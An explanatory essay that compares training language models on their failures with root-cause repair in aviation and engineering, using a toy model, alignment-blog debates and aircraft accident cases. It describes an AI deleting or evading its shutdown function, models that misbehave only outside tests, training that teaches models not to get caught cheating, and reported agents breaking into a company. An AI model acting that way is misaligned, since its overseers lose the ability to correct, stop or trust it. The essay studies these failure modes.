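# Training on failures compared with root-cause repair in engineering

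## How engineers repair a fault and how training changes a model

Root-cause repair, which is standard in aviation and civil engineering, means finding out what made something fail and changing that. Developers commonly correct large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training on failures. They collect examples of the misbehaviour and adjust the numbers inside the model until the misbehaviour becomes less likely. Both practices aim to stop a failure from happening again, but an engineer who redesigns a bracket should have a reason to think the bracket was at fault, while a developer can train a model on its bad answers, with some indication of what would have been better, without knowing what caused them.

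A root-cause fix targets a mechanism that investigation has identified as producing the failure. Symptom suppression stops the observed failure but leaves the mechanism that produced it able to cause harm. A method that skips the investigation seems likely to suppress symptoms more often, but this isn't certain, because engineers sometimes identify the wrong mechanism and training sometimes removes the one that caused the failure.

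### The engineer's procedure

*Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide* (Duphily, 2014), a manual for American space programmes, starts with containment, which means keeping the damage from spreading. Engineers then preserve the scene, because careless handling destroys evidence. If a technician loosens a fastener before checking its torque, nobody can find out whether it was tight. Next, the team defines the failure, collects the data from before it happened and lays out a timeline.

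The engineers also reproduce the failure when they can. If they can trigger the fault at will, they can test its suspected causes one at a time. When money or time runs short, according to Duphily, the team picks the most likely cause from the test data and never tries to replicate the failed condition.

Engineers find the mechanism behind a fault mostly by asking why it happened and ruling out wrong answers. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) describes a method in which the analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top of a tree and lists beneath it every event, condition and failed safeguard that might have led to it. The analyst then removes any candidate whose correction would not have prevented the outcome. If the evidence is incomplete, the analyst may call a cause "probable" and leave it on the tree until something disproves it.

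NASA illustrates root causes with a blown fuse that puts the lights out. Replacing the fuse addresses the nearest cause. The fuse blew because a wire short-circuited, and the wire may have short-circuited because the maintenance budget was too small to keep the wiring in order. NASA reserves the term "root cause" for causes like the budget. A comparison with AI models has to focus on the equivalent of the shorted wire, which is the physical or computational mechanism that produces the failure.

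Then the engineers design a change and verify that it works. Duphily distinguishes two kinds. A remedial action brings the failed unit back within its specification but does not remove the cause, so an identical unit may fail in the same way. A corrective action changes the design, manufacturing or testing to prevent the failure from recurring.

### The developer's procedure

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this by multiplying and adding billions of numbers called weights, which training changes.

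To train on failures, developers gather prompts on which the model misbehaved, along with better answers or scores for the answers it gave. From these the training software computes the loss, a single number measuring how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. Then it applies the update rule:

**new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient**

The gradient is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate is a small number, chosen by the developers, that sets the length of the step. Suppose a weight stands at 0.8, its gradient entry is 3 and the learning rate is one millionth. The new weight is 0.8 − 0.000003, or 0.799997. For a small enough step, the loss falls by about the learning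 rate times the sum of the squared gradient entries. The software repeats this for batch after batch of examples. (Most developers use refinements that rescale the step for each weight, but the principle is the same.)

The main training methods differ in where the loss comes from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models supply good answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) gives the usual formula for the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer, summed over the examples. An example adds about 2.3 to the loss if the model gives the supplied answer a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5.

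In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The goal is to maximize the expected score, which fits the rule above if the loss is the negative of the score. GRPO, a popular variant, compares several answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, so an example of misbehaviour can serve as the rejected answer in a pair.

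Developers often combine these methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT on a broad set of ideal responses, followed by RL with scores from several sources. None of the methods requires a hypothesis about why the model misbehaved, though a developer who has one can use it to choose the examples.

### What the update touches, and why people call it opaque

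"Every weight" is close to literally true. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked a 30-billion-weight model through RL and found that each update changed more than 99% of the weights in the full-precision copy that the training software keeps. The model runs on a less precise 16-bit copy, where rounding removed most of these changes, so only 0.6 to 0.7% of the weights differed. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to appear in that format. The weight of 0.8 would have to move by about 0.003, a thousand times the step in the example. The small steps still add up in the full-precision copy, and some eventually add up to enough to change the 16-bit copy.

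The rounding matters because the following finding might otherwise suggest that RL makes targeted repairs. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. RL and related methods such as DPO left 68.5 to 96% of the stored weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% for SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which adapted its count to the 16-bit format, found a similar gap, with 36 to 92% unchanged after RL and typically 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT.

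RL does alter fewer stored weights, but 0.6% of 30 billion is still about 180 million weights in a single update. Mukherjee and colleagues found the altered weights scattered across nearly all of the model's weight matrices. The sets of altered weights also overlapped more than chance would predict, even when the training data differed. If training on different data changes many of the same weights, the location of a change is probably a poor guide to the fault that prompted it.

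Developers can print the whole gradient for such an update and the value of every weight before and after it. The update is still opaque because they can't tell from those numbers which features of a prompt the model now responds to, or what intermediate steps it takes to reach an answer. Many different internal changes would fit the same training examples, and developers can't tell from the loss which of them took place. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are less able to design specific behaviours than in traditional software and that "you're sort of growing it."

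An inspector also cannot examine the repaired part of a model, because there is no separate part. SFT and RL from human feedback (RL with scores derived from people's preferences) change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues against the common picture of fine-tuning as a detachable safety filter on a neutral core.

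### Diagnosis, removal and containment

People use "fixed" to mean different things. Diagnosing a fault means establishing its cause, removing it means eliminating that cause, and containing it means limiting the harm from a cause that is still there. Any of these can happen without the others.

Aviation regulators sometimes have operators manage a known fault without removing it. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, which operators must obey. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016) sorts these directives into two main categories. Some require repeated inspection or maintenance to manage the condition, so airlines knowingly fly aircraft with the hazard still present. Others require a modification that removes the condition, and the agency gives the example of replacing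 a defective part. Such a modification may serve as a "terminating action" that ends the need for inspections.

Engineers also have a recognised method for the opposite case, removing a fault without diagnosing it. Duphily calls it worst-case change-out. When a team can't establish the exact cause of an anomaly, it replaces every component that might have caused it. This removes the fault if the faulty component was among those replaced, though the team doesn't learn which one it was. Otherwise, the fault remains in the aircraft or satellite.

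Training on failures is more like swapping parts without a diagnosis than like ordinary root-cause repair. Developers try to remove the fault and may succeed without knowing its cause. Training is better guided than a random swap, because the gradient measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on the bad examples, but this measurement does not explain the mechanism behind the fault.

AI developers use containment as well. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual layers as training the model to refuse harmful prompts, then filtering its inputs and outputs. Trained refusals and filters can be hard to tell apart from outside. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. The model itself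 was also trained to refuse, so a downloaded copy still gives refusals even though it runs without those filters.

OpenAI once contained and removed a fault before fully diagnosing it, an order that would look odd in an accident investigation. In April 2025 the company released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Staff first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which removed whatever the update had introduced. Several days later OpenAI was still working out the full explanation. Its early assessment was that several changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

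That explanation concerns the training process rather than anything inside the model, and AI diagnoses often stop at this level. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces many failures to accidental patterns in the training data. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model replies that this is incorrect, and the paper attributes such errors to surface cues picked up in training. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) looks for phrases that tend to accompany failure. On school mathematics problems, a small model's attempts succeeded 24% of the time when they contained phrases such as "Let's recheck", compared with 44% for the rest. Developers can use this pattern to choose better training data, although such phrases may be a sign that the attempt had already gone wrong.

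Such findings are useful even when the model's inner workings remain unclear. If developers learn which data caused a fault and leave that data out next time, the next model may never acquire the fault, which is close to what Duphily means by corrective action. Training the existing model further is more like remedial action on one unit, and it may or may not reach the mechanism behind the fault. Unlike the airline, which knows that the hazard in its inspected aircraft is still present, a developer may believe that the fault is gone once the bad examples stop producing bad answers.

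### Four checks on a repair

Four checks help to tell a removed cause from a suppressed symptom, and they apply to a wing spar as well as to a language model:

1. Does the failure recur in new conditions?
2. Does it return after later changes?
3. Did wanted behaviour disappear along with it?
4. Is the faulty mechanism still in use?

For example, a laptop might overheat and shut down because dust has clogged its fan. Instead of cleaning the fan, the owner halves the processor's speed. This makes the laptop slower, but it stops the shutdowns at the desk, on the sofa and on a hot train, so the repair works in new conditions. Two months later, a system update restores the default settings. The fan is still clogged, so the laptop shuts down again that afternoon, and the repair fails the check on later changes.

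Aircraft operators are legally required to maintain any modification that an airworthiness directive requires, so that later work does not reintroduce the unsafe condition. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected operators' argument that a directive stops applying once they have done what it requires. For a language model, the later change is usually more training, and OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. When further training brings back a behaviour that had been trained away, researchers call it reactivation. A fault's return is strong evidence that its cause survived, but not proof, because a later change can also create the same fault afresh.

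The check on new conditions covers only the conditions somebody thought to try. Lost behaviour is a particular concern in AI because, as Lin points out, behaviours share weights, so an update that discourages one kind of answer can disturb others. Testers can look for recurrence, a later return and lost behaviour by watching what the system does, but someone has to look inside to find out whether the mechanism is still in use. An engineer can often take out the part and examine it. An AI researcher first has to find the circuit, the small set of components that carries out the computation, or test suspected components by activation patching, which swaps in their values from another run.

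Engineers can look for the cause of a fault and still miss it. Duphily mentions a launch vehicle whose shroud, the protective nose covering, failed to separate. The investigators missed the root cause, and a shroud failed on the next flight. Developers can also remove a cause through training without having looked for it, so having a diagnosis step doesn't settle which practice more often leaves the cause in place.

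## The theoretical case: what a falling loss does and does not guarantee

Developers hope that when the loss falls, whatever produced the bad outputs is gone. The theoretical case against training on failures is that this doesn't follow, and it rests on three premises:

1. Many different internal changes would stop the same observed failures.
2. Training tends to end at a change that lies near the starting weights.
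3. The loss comes out the same whether a change removes the cause or merely offsets it.

If these premises are true, training ends at a nearby change that stops the failures, but that change removes the cause only through luck or well-chosen data. Developers therefore can't rule out, by watching the loss, that training has only suppressed the symptoms. It doesn't follow that training usually does this.

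### How strong the premises are

Many different changes to a model can fit the same training examples. Suppose a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions whenever a user claims to be a doctor, and developers train it on a thousand such conversations with refusals as the target responses. The model might stop treating a claimed profession as permission. Or it might start refusing whenever the word "doctor" appears, in which case a user who claims to be a nurse still gets the instructions. Both changes produce a refusal on every training example, and a model with billions of weights can represent either.

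The claim about nearness is exact only for simple models. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the loss is the squared error and the steps are small, then plain gradient descent ends at the set of weights closest to the starting weights that fits the examples perfectly, if one exists. No such rule holds for a language model. Fine-tuning typically uses small learning rates and far fewer examples than the original training, and Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that RL leaves most stored weights unchanged is consistent with the claim. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, and refinements to gradient descent that rescale the step for each weight can change which solution training reaches.

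The claim about the loss holds for SFT, RL and DPO, since all three compute the loss from the model's answers and the probabilities it gives them. Developers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and could in principle gradually remove a fault that no longer affects the outputs. But it would remove unused skills just as readily, and if a fault shares its weights with a useful skill, training on examples that use the skill will keep those weights from decaying.

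### A worked example

The following illustration is far simpler than any language model, which makes it possible to work out exactly where training stops. A model misbehaves by an amount y:

**y = a·c − b·s**

Here c is 1 when a temptation is present, such as a chance to cheat on a coding task, and 0 when it is absent. s marks a feature of the test setting, such as a file name that appears only in tests. The weight a is the strength of the tendency to cheat, and b is the strength of a brake that works only when the test feature is present. At the start a = 2 and b = 0, so the model's misbehavior y is 2 whenever a temptation is present. The loss is y²/2, and its gradient is y·c with respect to a and −y·s with respect to b.

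Suppose every failure in the training data has c = 1 and s = 1. Each update then lowers a by the learning rate times y and raises b by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes a to 1.8 and b to 0.2, which cuts y from 2 to 1.6. Another step takes them to 1.64 and 0.36, and y to 1.28. The two weights meet at a = b = 1, where y and the gradient are both zero, so training stops. The model now passes every test, but when the test feature is absent (s = 0), y is 1, so half the original tendency remains.

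Any pair with a = b would have given zero loss. Removing the tendency altogether (a = 0, b = 0) and leaving it untouched while adding a brake of equal strength (a = 2, b = 2) are both solutions at a distance of 2 from the starting point. Gradient descent stops halfway between them because that point is only about 1.4 away.

A more prominent test feature makes the result worse. If s = 3, each update changes b three times as much as a, so most of the correction comes from the brake. Training stops at a = 1.8 and b = 0.6, and 90% of the tendency remains when the feature is absent. In general, the share that remains is s²/(1 + s²), so a faint feature with s = 0.1 leaves about 1%.

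Training does remove the cause if the data also include failures from outside the test setting. In those examples s = 0 and the brake has no effect, so their loss reaches zero only if a is 0. The test examples then require b to be 0 as well.

Harmless examples can have the same effect, depending on when they are used. At a = b = 1, a test with no temptation (c = 0, s = 1) gives y = −1, which might stand for excessive caution, such as refusing a legitimate request. If the developers include such tests from the start, with zero as the wanted value, both a and b have to end at 0. If they train on the harmless tests only afterwards, b falls to 0 but a stays at 1, because a has no influence on examples without a temptation. The cheating then returns in tests at half its original strength, a small case of reactivation.

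| Training examples | Final a | Final b | Tendency left when s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with s = 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Failures with s = 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 90% |
| Failures with s = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Failures with s = 1 and failures with s = 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Failures with s = 1 together with harmless tests | 0 | 0 | none |
| Failures with s = 1, then harmless tests alone | 1 | 0 | 50% |

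The gradient from training on failures does reduce a, the strength of the cause, because the cause contributes to the bad outputs. How far a falls depends on how many of the relevant situations the training examples include. If the temptation never arises in training, a doesn't change.

Even with good coverage, the loss can fall almost to zero long before the cause is gone. If one failure in a hundred comes from outside the test setting, both weights are close to 1 after about 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. By then the average loss has fallen by more than 99%, while about half the tendency remains. Further training will eventually remove it, but takes roughly another 1,400 steps to halve what is left.

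Real models have no weight labelled "brake", and developers seldom know which features of their examples could serve as one. The illustration also puts the tendency and the brake in separate weights, but in a language model they would probably overlap with each other and with much else.

### Training away the problems that people can see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022), a researcher in alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), writes that most technical fields make progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that RL from human feedback breaks this loop at the second step, seeing what goes wrong.

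Wentworth compares it to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others, so it fails silently. Customers are no better off, and the executive has lost information needed to improve the product. Human feedback has the same weakness because people score what they can see. He mentions a neural network that learned to hold a hand in front of a ball, which made it look to a human observer as if it had grasped the ball.

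Training can make a model's remaining problems harder to detect on average, even if no single problem gets worse. Suppose a model has 100 faults, testers can detect 80 of them, and training removes 72 of those. The model has far fewer faults, but testers can't detect 20 of the 28 that remain. The ball example is worse, because the training itself produced a behaviour that fooled the observer.

In the worked example, the model misbehaves by 2 both in tests and elsewhere before training. After training, it misbehaves by 0 in tests and by 1 elsewhere. It is safer, but the developers no longer have evidence that anything is wrong.

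A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it sets up a false dichotomy between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and if the difficulty of alignment lies on a spectrum, those fixes might be enough to turn a failure into a success. The commenter expected feedback to help "if not overused". Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so safety researchers gain little by working on the same technique. He also gave a probability close to 1 that iteration fails to align human-level general AI.

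That reply is about how safety researchers should spend their time. The two disagree less than they seem to about what training does to a fault, since Wentworth accepts that feedback will probably fix some problems in the short term. Neither gives a way to estimate the ratio of fixed problems to hidden ones, and I doubt that theory alone could.

Engineers can also miss problems when they iterate. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did its damage over decades. No laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed the problem in time. Root-cause repair can only start once somebody has noticed a failure, so it doesn't protect against unnoticed harms.

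A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, accepts most of these worries but doubts that they make failure certain. It imagines a very careful project that starts with an AI trained to accept correction and improves it step by step. Multiplying rough guesses for three kinds of danger gives the project about an 11% chance of success.

Wentworth's answer to that essay bears on the premise about the loss. He argued that if developers reward a model for reporting that it has searched its own reasoning for problems, they select for reports that sound like the result of a search, and put no direct pressure on the model to do the search. The essay's author responded with the example of a student who keeps passing algebra tests. Passing one test proves little, but if the student also solves harder problems with the examiner out of the room, it is reasonable to conclude that the student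 knows algebra. Wentworth countered that people who rely on such indirect measures often turn out to be measuring something else.

Both are partly right. Training on outputs does change the internals, since the gradient adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output. But it can only correct a process that affects the outputs in the training data. The student's harder tests resemble the check on new conditions, and they are informative to the extent that the student can't tell when somebody is watching.

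### Patches and agents that search for a way round them

On a more pessimistic view, some faults will keep coming back however often developers correct them. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an article on a website about AI alignment, uses the term for a problem that simple fixes don't solve but only recreate somewhere else.

Its main example is a shutdown button. Programmers write a shutdown function into an AI, and the AI deletes the function because it can achieve its goals better by staying on. The programmers add a large penalty for deleting or blocking the function. The AI then writes a new function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise that too, so it builds a separate program to continue its work while it is technically off. People call this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. When a patch blocks the best plan, the next-best plan is often very similar to the blocked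 one.

This argument applies only to an agent that searches for the next-best plan, has a goal that survives the patch, and has so many options that the programmers can't list all the bad ones. In the shutdown example, the penalties make the agent rate certain plans lower but leave its original goal in place. Training on failures changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so it might change the goal too. Many faults also involve no goal. If a model gets a sum wrong because of a surface cue in the question, correcting it doesn't make the model search for another way to get sums wrong.

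The search can also happen outside the model, through RL, where the model produces many answers and training reinforces those that score well. If developers penalise one way of cheating on a test but still reward passing it, RL may reinforce a similar cheat that the penalty doesn't cover. SFT on good answers carries less of this risk because it trains the model to imitate those answers instead of rewarding whatever scores well.

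Arbital also describes patch resistance that comes from the complexity of what people want. In its example, a programmer builds an AI to make people smile, and it proposes pinning their lips into position. The programmer redefines the goal as pleasure, and the AI proposes heroin. The programmer then bans artificial drugs, and the AI proposes genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates. Each correction rules out one extreme, but the simplified goal still has its maximum somewhere nobody intended. The problem also depends on the system pursuing the goal hard enough to reach such extremes. Arbital therefore expects patches that work at one level of capability to break at a much higher one, so greater capability is another later change that might make a repair fail.

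### Is patching planes any different?

In 2026 two bloggers argued over whether aviation supports this pessimism or undermines it. Nicholas Decker's *AI Alignment is the Default* criticises AI 2040, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the existing systems for alignment research. Decker writes that there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash and that "we patch little problems" as they arise. He expects the same of AI. Aviation also tests in advance, builds in redundancy and monitors for anything unusual, rather than waiting for crashes. For AI, Decker thinks the most important step is to have AI systems align and monitor one another, which he believes people can do without understanding the systems' inner workings.

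Decker's example of a little problem is metal fatigue in an engine, which regulators address by requiring inspections. He is right that aviation manages without a grand theory, and the airworthiness directives that require repeated inspections show that it sometimes leaves a hazard in place. But somebody had to establish that metal fatigue caused the crash before anyone could know to inspect engines for it. The inspections contain a hazard whose mechanism is known, whereas a developer who trains on failures may not know what causes them. Testing and redundancy fit his comparison better, since both can help against undiagnosed faults.

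Scott Alexander replied with a thought experiment in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he tries to escape. He eventually stops trying, so the demons conclude that beatings work and plan to make a million copies of him, each far stronger than they are. Alexander asks whether the beatings have removed Decker's wish to escape or only taught him that escape is unwise while he is weak.

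Alexander makes the same point with a child punished for stealing cookies. The child might lose the taste for cookies, come to fear punishment, accept that stealing is wrong or learn not to get caught. He suspects that training affects AI through some mixture of these. He argues that developers who reward a model for success, even on impossible tasks, and penalise it only when they catch it cheating are teaching it not to get caught. Still, he worries less about a single badly built test than about the chance that training as a whole pushes models towards goals nobody intended. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which had already been through ordinary alignment training, broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

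Alexander's list of lessons vividly illustrates how many changes can fit the same examples. In the worked example, losing the taste for cookies corresponds to lowering a, and learning not to get caught corresponds to raising b. His analogy is a weaker guide to which lesson a model will learn. A beating gives Decker a reason to hide his wish to escape, but does not directly alter the brain cells behind it. A gradient update does adjust the weights that contributed to the bad output, including those that carry the unwanted tendency. Alexander does not claim to know what training will produce, and allows that it might instil lasting good values. He places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and people.

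A reader of Decker's post suggested that both sides expect future systems to resemble present ones with more intelligence, but disagree about what present ones are like. Decker thinks current AI already does what people want, while his critics think it only appears to. If the reader is right, the disagreement is largely about whether present repairs have removed the causes of misbehaviour, which is an empirical question.

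Decker has since put more weight on containment. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) treats AI as a real risk and describes the danger as an AI that evades its monitoring systems for long enough to do great damage. He thinks companies can reduce that risk by spending more on monitoring during training or by delaying when a risky situation arises. Neither measure requires training to have removed the fault.

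### Why training might remove the cause after all

Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, expects early AI agents to misbehave and get caught, and asks whether training on those incidents will make them sneakier or better behaved. He hypothesises that it will generally remove the misbehaviour, because "propensities flip faster than capabilities". A model might need new skills to become sneaky in a robust and general way, and in his experience these take many training steps to learn. Changing what a model tends to do may take only a few examples.

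If Clymer is right, it helps developers that training ends at a nearby change, because removing the tendency is a smaller change than hiding it, which would require building something new. In the worked example, this happens when the test feature is faint (s = 0.1). The brake is then an inefficient way to lower the loss, and training removes almost all of the tendency.

Clymer's document proposes an experiment and reports no results of its own. The plan starts with a model that misbehaves often in "deployment" and much less often in "testing". Researchers find the cases where it misbehaves in testing, train it on good answers to those prompts and check that it is still as useful as before. Then they measure how often it misbehaves in deployment. They repeat this with deployment settings that are progressively harder to tell from testing. A prompt containing the year 2024 is easy to recognise,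 while working out the date from news headlines is harder. Clymer wants to test the prediction, based on the worked example, that training removes more of the misbehaviour as recognition gets harder.

He uses the same reasoning to discount an earlier experiment in which training failed to remove a planted fault. That fault depended on a very simple trigger, so the model needed hardly any skill to keep it. (Experiments with planted faults have since tested the question more directly.)

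The hypothesis is less reassuring if a model can already tell tests from real use. It would then need no new skill to behave well only in tests, and it might learn to do so from as few examples as it would need to stop misbehaving altogether. Clymer's argument therefore seems best suited to models that are still poor at recognising tests. He also warns that a model trained to have a fault may poorly represent one that acquired it naturally. If faults that researchers trained in for longer also take longer to train out, the results of such experiments would partly depend on how the researchers planted the fault.

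## Case reports from aviation and civil engineering

Engineers don't always follow the procedure in their own manuals. This section describes what they did after serious failures in three cases from aviation and one from bridge building. In all three aviation cases, the first repair did not remove the cause.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet belonging to the British airline BOAC broke up in flight and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC stopped flying Comets, and de Havilland began modifying the aircraft without knowing what had failed. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the company tried "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested".

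Its list of suspected causes included control-surface flutter, engine fire, a broken turbine blade and wing fatigue. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the metal alone. The list did not include cabin fatigue, so this fleet-wide version of Duphily's worst-case change-out missed the faulty part. Comets resumed flying on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

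De Havilland believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board agreed, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin to that level, although the rules required only one and a third times the working pressure. In 1953 it also ran a fatigue test, in which a cabin section lasted 16,000 pressure cycles before cracking at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to fly about 10,000 times, so the result looked reassuring.

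De Havilland ran the fatigue test on the same cabin section that it had already taken to double pressure. The high pressure had permanently deformed, or cold-worked, the metal at the window corners, which can make metal more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in passenger service had gone through that treatment, so the test overstated the life of their cabins, which was nearer 1,000 flights.

After the crash near Naples, the investigators tried to reproduce the failure. They put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights into a water tank, filled the cabin with water, and pumped more in and out to simulate the pressure changes of repeated flights. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that split in the tank wouldn't explode, and the team could repair it and continue testing. After 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window.

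This showed that cabin fatigue could destroy a Comet, but not that it had destroyed the one near Elba. The investigators then used a scale model to work out where the wreckage would have fallen if the break had begun at a window, and moved the search there. Within hours the searchers recovered a piece of the cabin roof with two squarish openings for a radio direction finder, and the metal around them showed signs of fatigue. The find was strong evidence for the diagnosis because the investigators had used it to predict where the wreckage would be.

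The first repair failed on an ordinary flight, that of the Naples aircraft, because none of the modifications had touched the mechanism behind the failure. The second repair was a redesign. Comets took four years to return to commercial service, as the Comet 4, and rival manufacturers took much of the market in the meantime. The British government conceded in Parliament that the Comet 1 could not return to airline use without "extensive and costly modifications" (Hansard, 1955). The lasting repair therefore caused a large loss of wanted behaviour. Regulators also changed the test that had misled everybody. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run cabin fatigue tests on a cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

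### The DC-10 cargo door

De Havilland acted without a diagnosis. McDonnell Douglas had a good diagnosis of the DC-10's fault after the first accident, but the same fault still destroyed a DC-10 later.

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so the pressure inside the aircraft tended to push it open instead of holding it shut. An electric motor drove hooks around a bar on the door frame. The baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind the hooks and closed a small vent in the door. The closed vent was meant to show the handler that the door was locked.

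On 12 June 1972 the hooks on the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 stopped short of their final position. The baggage handler forced the door's handle down with his knee. The linkage behind it flexed, so the handle and the vent both closed even though the locking pins had not engaged. The door blew off at almost 12,000 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the full pressure still in the cabin above made the floor partly collapse onto the control cables. The pilots managed to land, and everybody survived.

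The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, identified the fault and recommended two changes. One would make it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were in place. The other would add vents between the cabin and the hold so that the floor would survive if a door did open. The FAA could have ordered both in an airworthiness directive. Instead, its administrator made an informal agreement with the head of the company's Douglas division, and Douglas dealt with the problem through service bulletins (a manufacturer's advice to operators). Douglas provided a support plate to stiffen the linkage and a peephole for handlers to check one of the pins, but it did not add the floor vents.

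On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door minutes after leaving Paris. This time the collapsing floor disabled the controls, and 346 people died. The French investigators found that the aircraft had no support plate, although the manufacturer's records showed that workers had fitted one. The pins were also misadjusted, which made it easier to close the handle on an unlocked door. The man who closed the door had never learned what the peephole was for.

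The repair made those errors likely, although any of them can look like the cause. It left in place a door that could appear locked when it wasn't, and relied on people to notice each time. It also failed the check on later changes, since a small maintenance error was enough to undo it. Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the door, had predicted something like this in an internal memorandum two weeks after Windsor. He pointed out that a door had already blown out in a ground test in 1970, collapsing the floor, and that Douglas had responded by adding the vent. Windsor was therefore a failure of an earlier patch. After Paris, the FAA did issue directives requiring a redesigned lock and, later, floors that could withstand a sudden loss of pressure in the hold.

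### The MD-11 engine mount

The most recent case involves the MD-11, the DC-10's successor. On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, tore away from a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died.

Two metal lugs at the back of the pylon grip a spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing fastens them to the wing. The bearing sits in a steel ring called a race, with a grease groove cut into its inner surface. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes a race that had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started around the whole edge of the groove and covered about 75% of the broken surface. A split race no longer spreads the load evenly, so the lugs begin to crack as well.

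Boeing, which took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known about broken races for 23 years. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) sets out the history from evidence at an NTSB hearing in May 2026:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An operator reports a broken race and a bent lug | Boeing advises replacing the bearing at once and the lug assembly at the next heavy maintenance |
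| September 2007 | Mechanics find a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with 6,058 flights | Boeing's safety review board decides it is "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | Boeing recommends a new bearing without the groove, and does not mention the cracked lug | UPS decides that it need not act |
| February 2011 | After three more reports, Boeing updates its letter, again without mentioning lug damage | UPS comes to the same conclusion |
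| 2014 | Boeing asks to start detailed structural inspections of the lugs at 29,260 flights instead of 19,900 | The FAA agrees |

Boeing had found the mechanism and designed a part that removed it. But before both lugs broke in Louisville, the company mistakenly believed that a broken bearing would not make the lugs fail, and that if one lug did break, the other would hold.

Because of that belief, Boeing treated the redesign as optional. The NTSB notes that the 2011 letter recommended the new bearing only when mechanics found an old one unserviceable, and did not forbid them to fit another of the old design. A mechanic could therefore replace a cracked bearing with one that had the same design flaw, which is what Duphily means by a remedial action. Boeing also told operators to look for race fragments protruding from the lugs, which appear only after the race has split.

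The company's assurance that the failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition" is harder to understand given that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin used the words "safety of flight condition" for failures of this kind of race. The former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti pointed to the bulletin in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also recalled a DC-10 that crashed in 1979 when an engine came off. American Airlines had removed that engine to inspect the same bearing, and maintenance workers damaged the mount while using a forklift to put the engine back. The check on lost behaviour should catch this sort of harm, where a precaution against one fault introduces a worse one.

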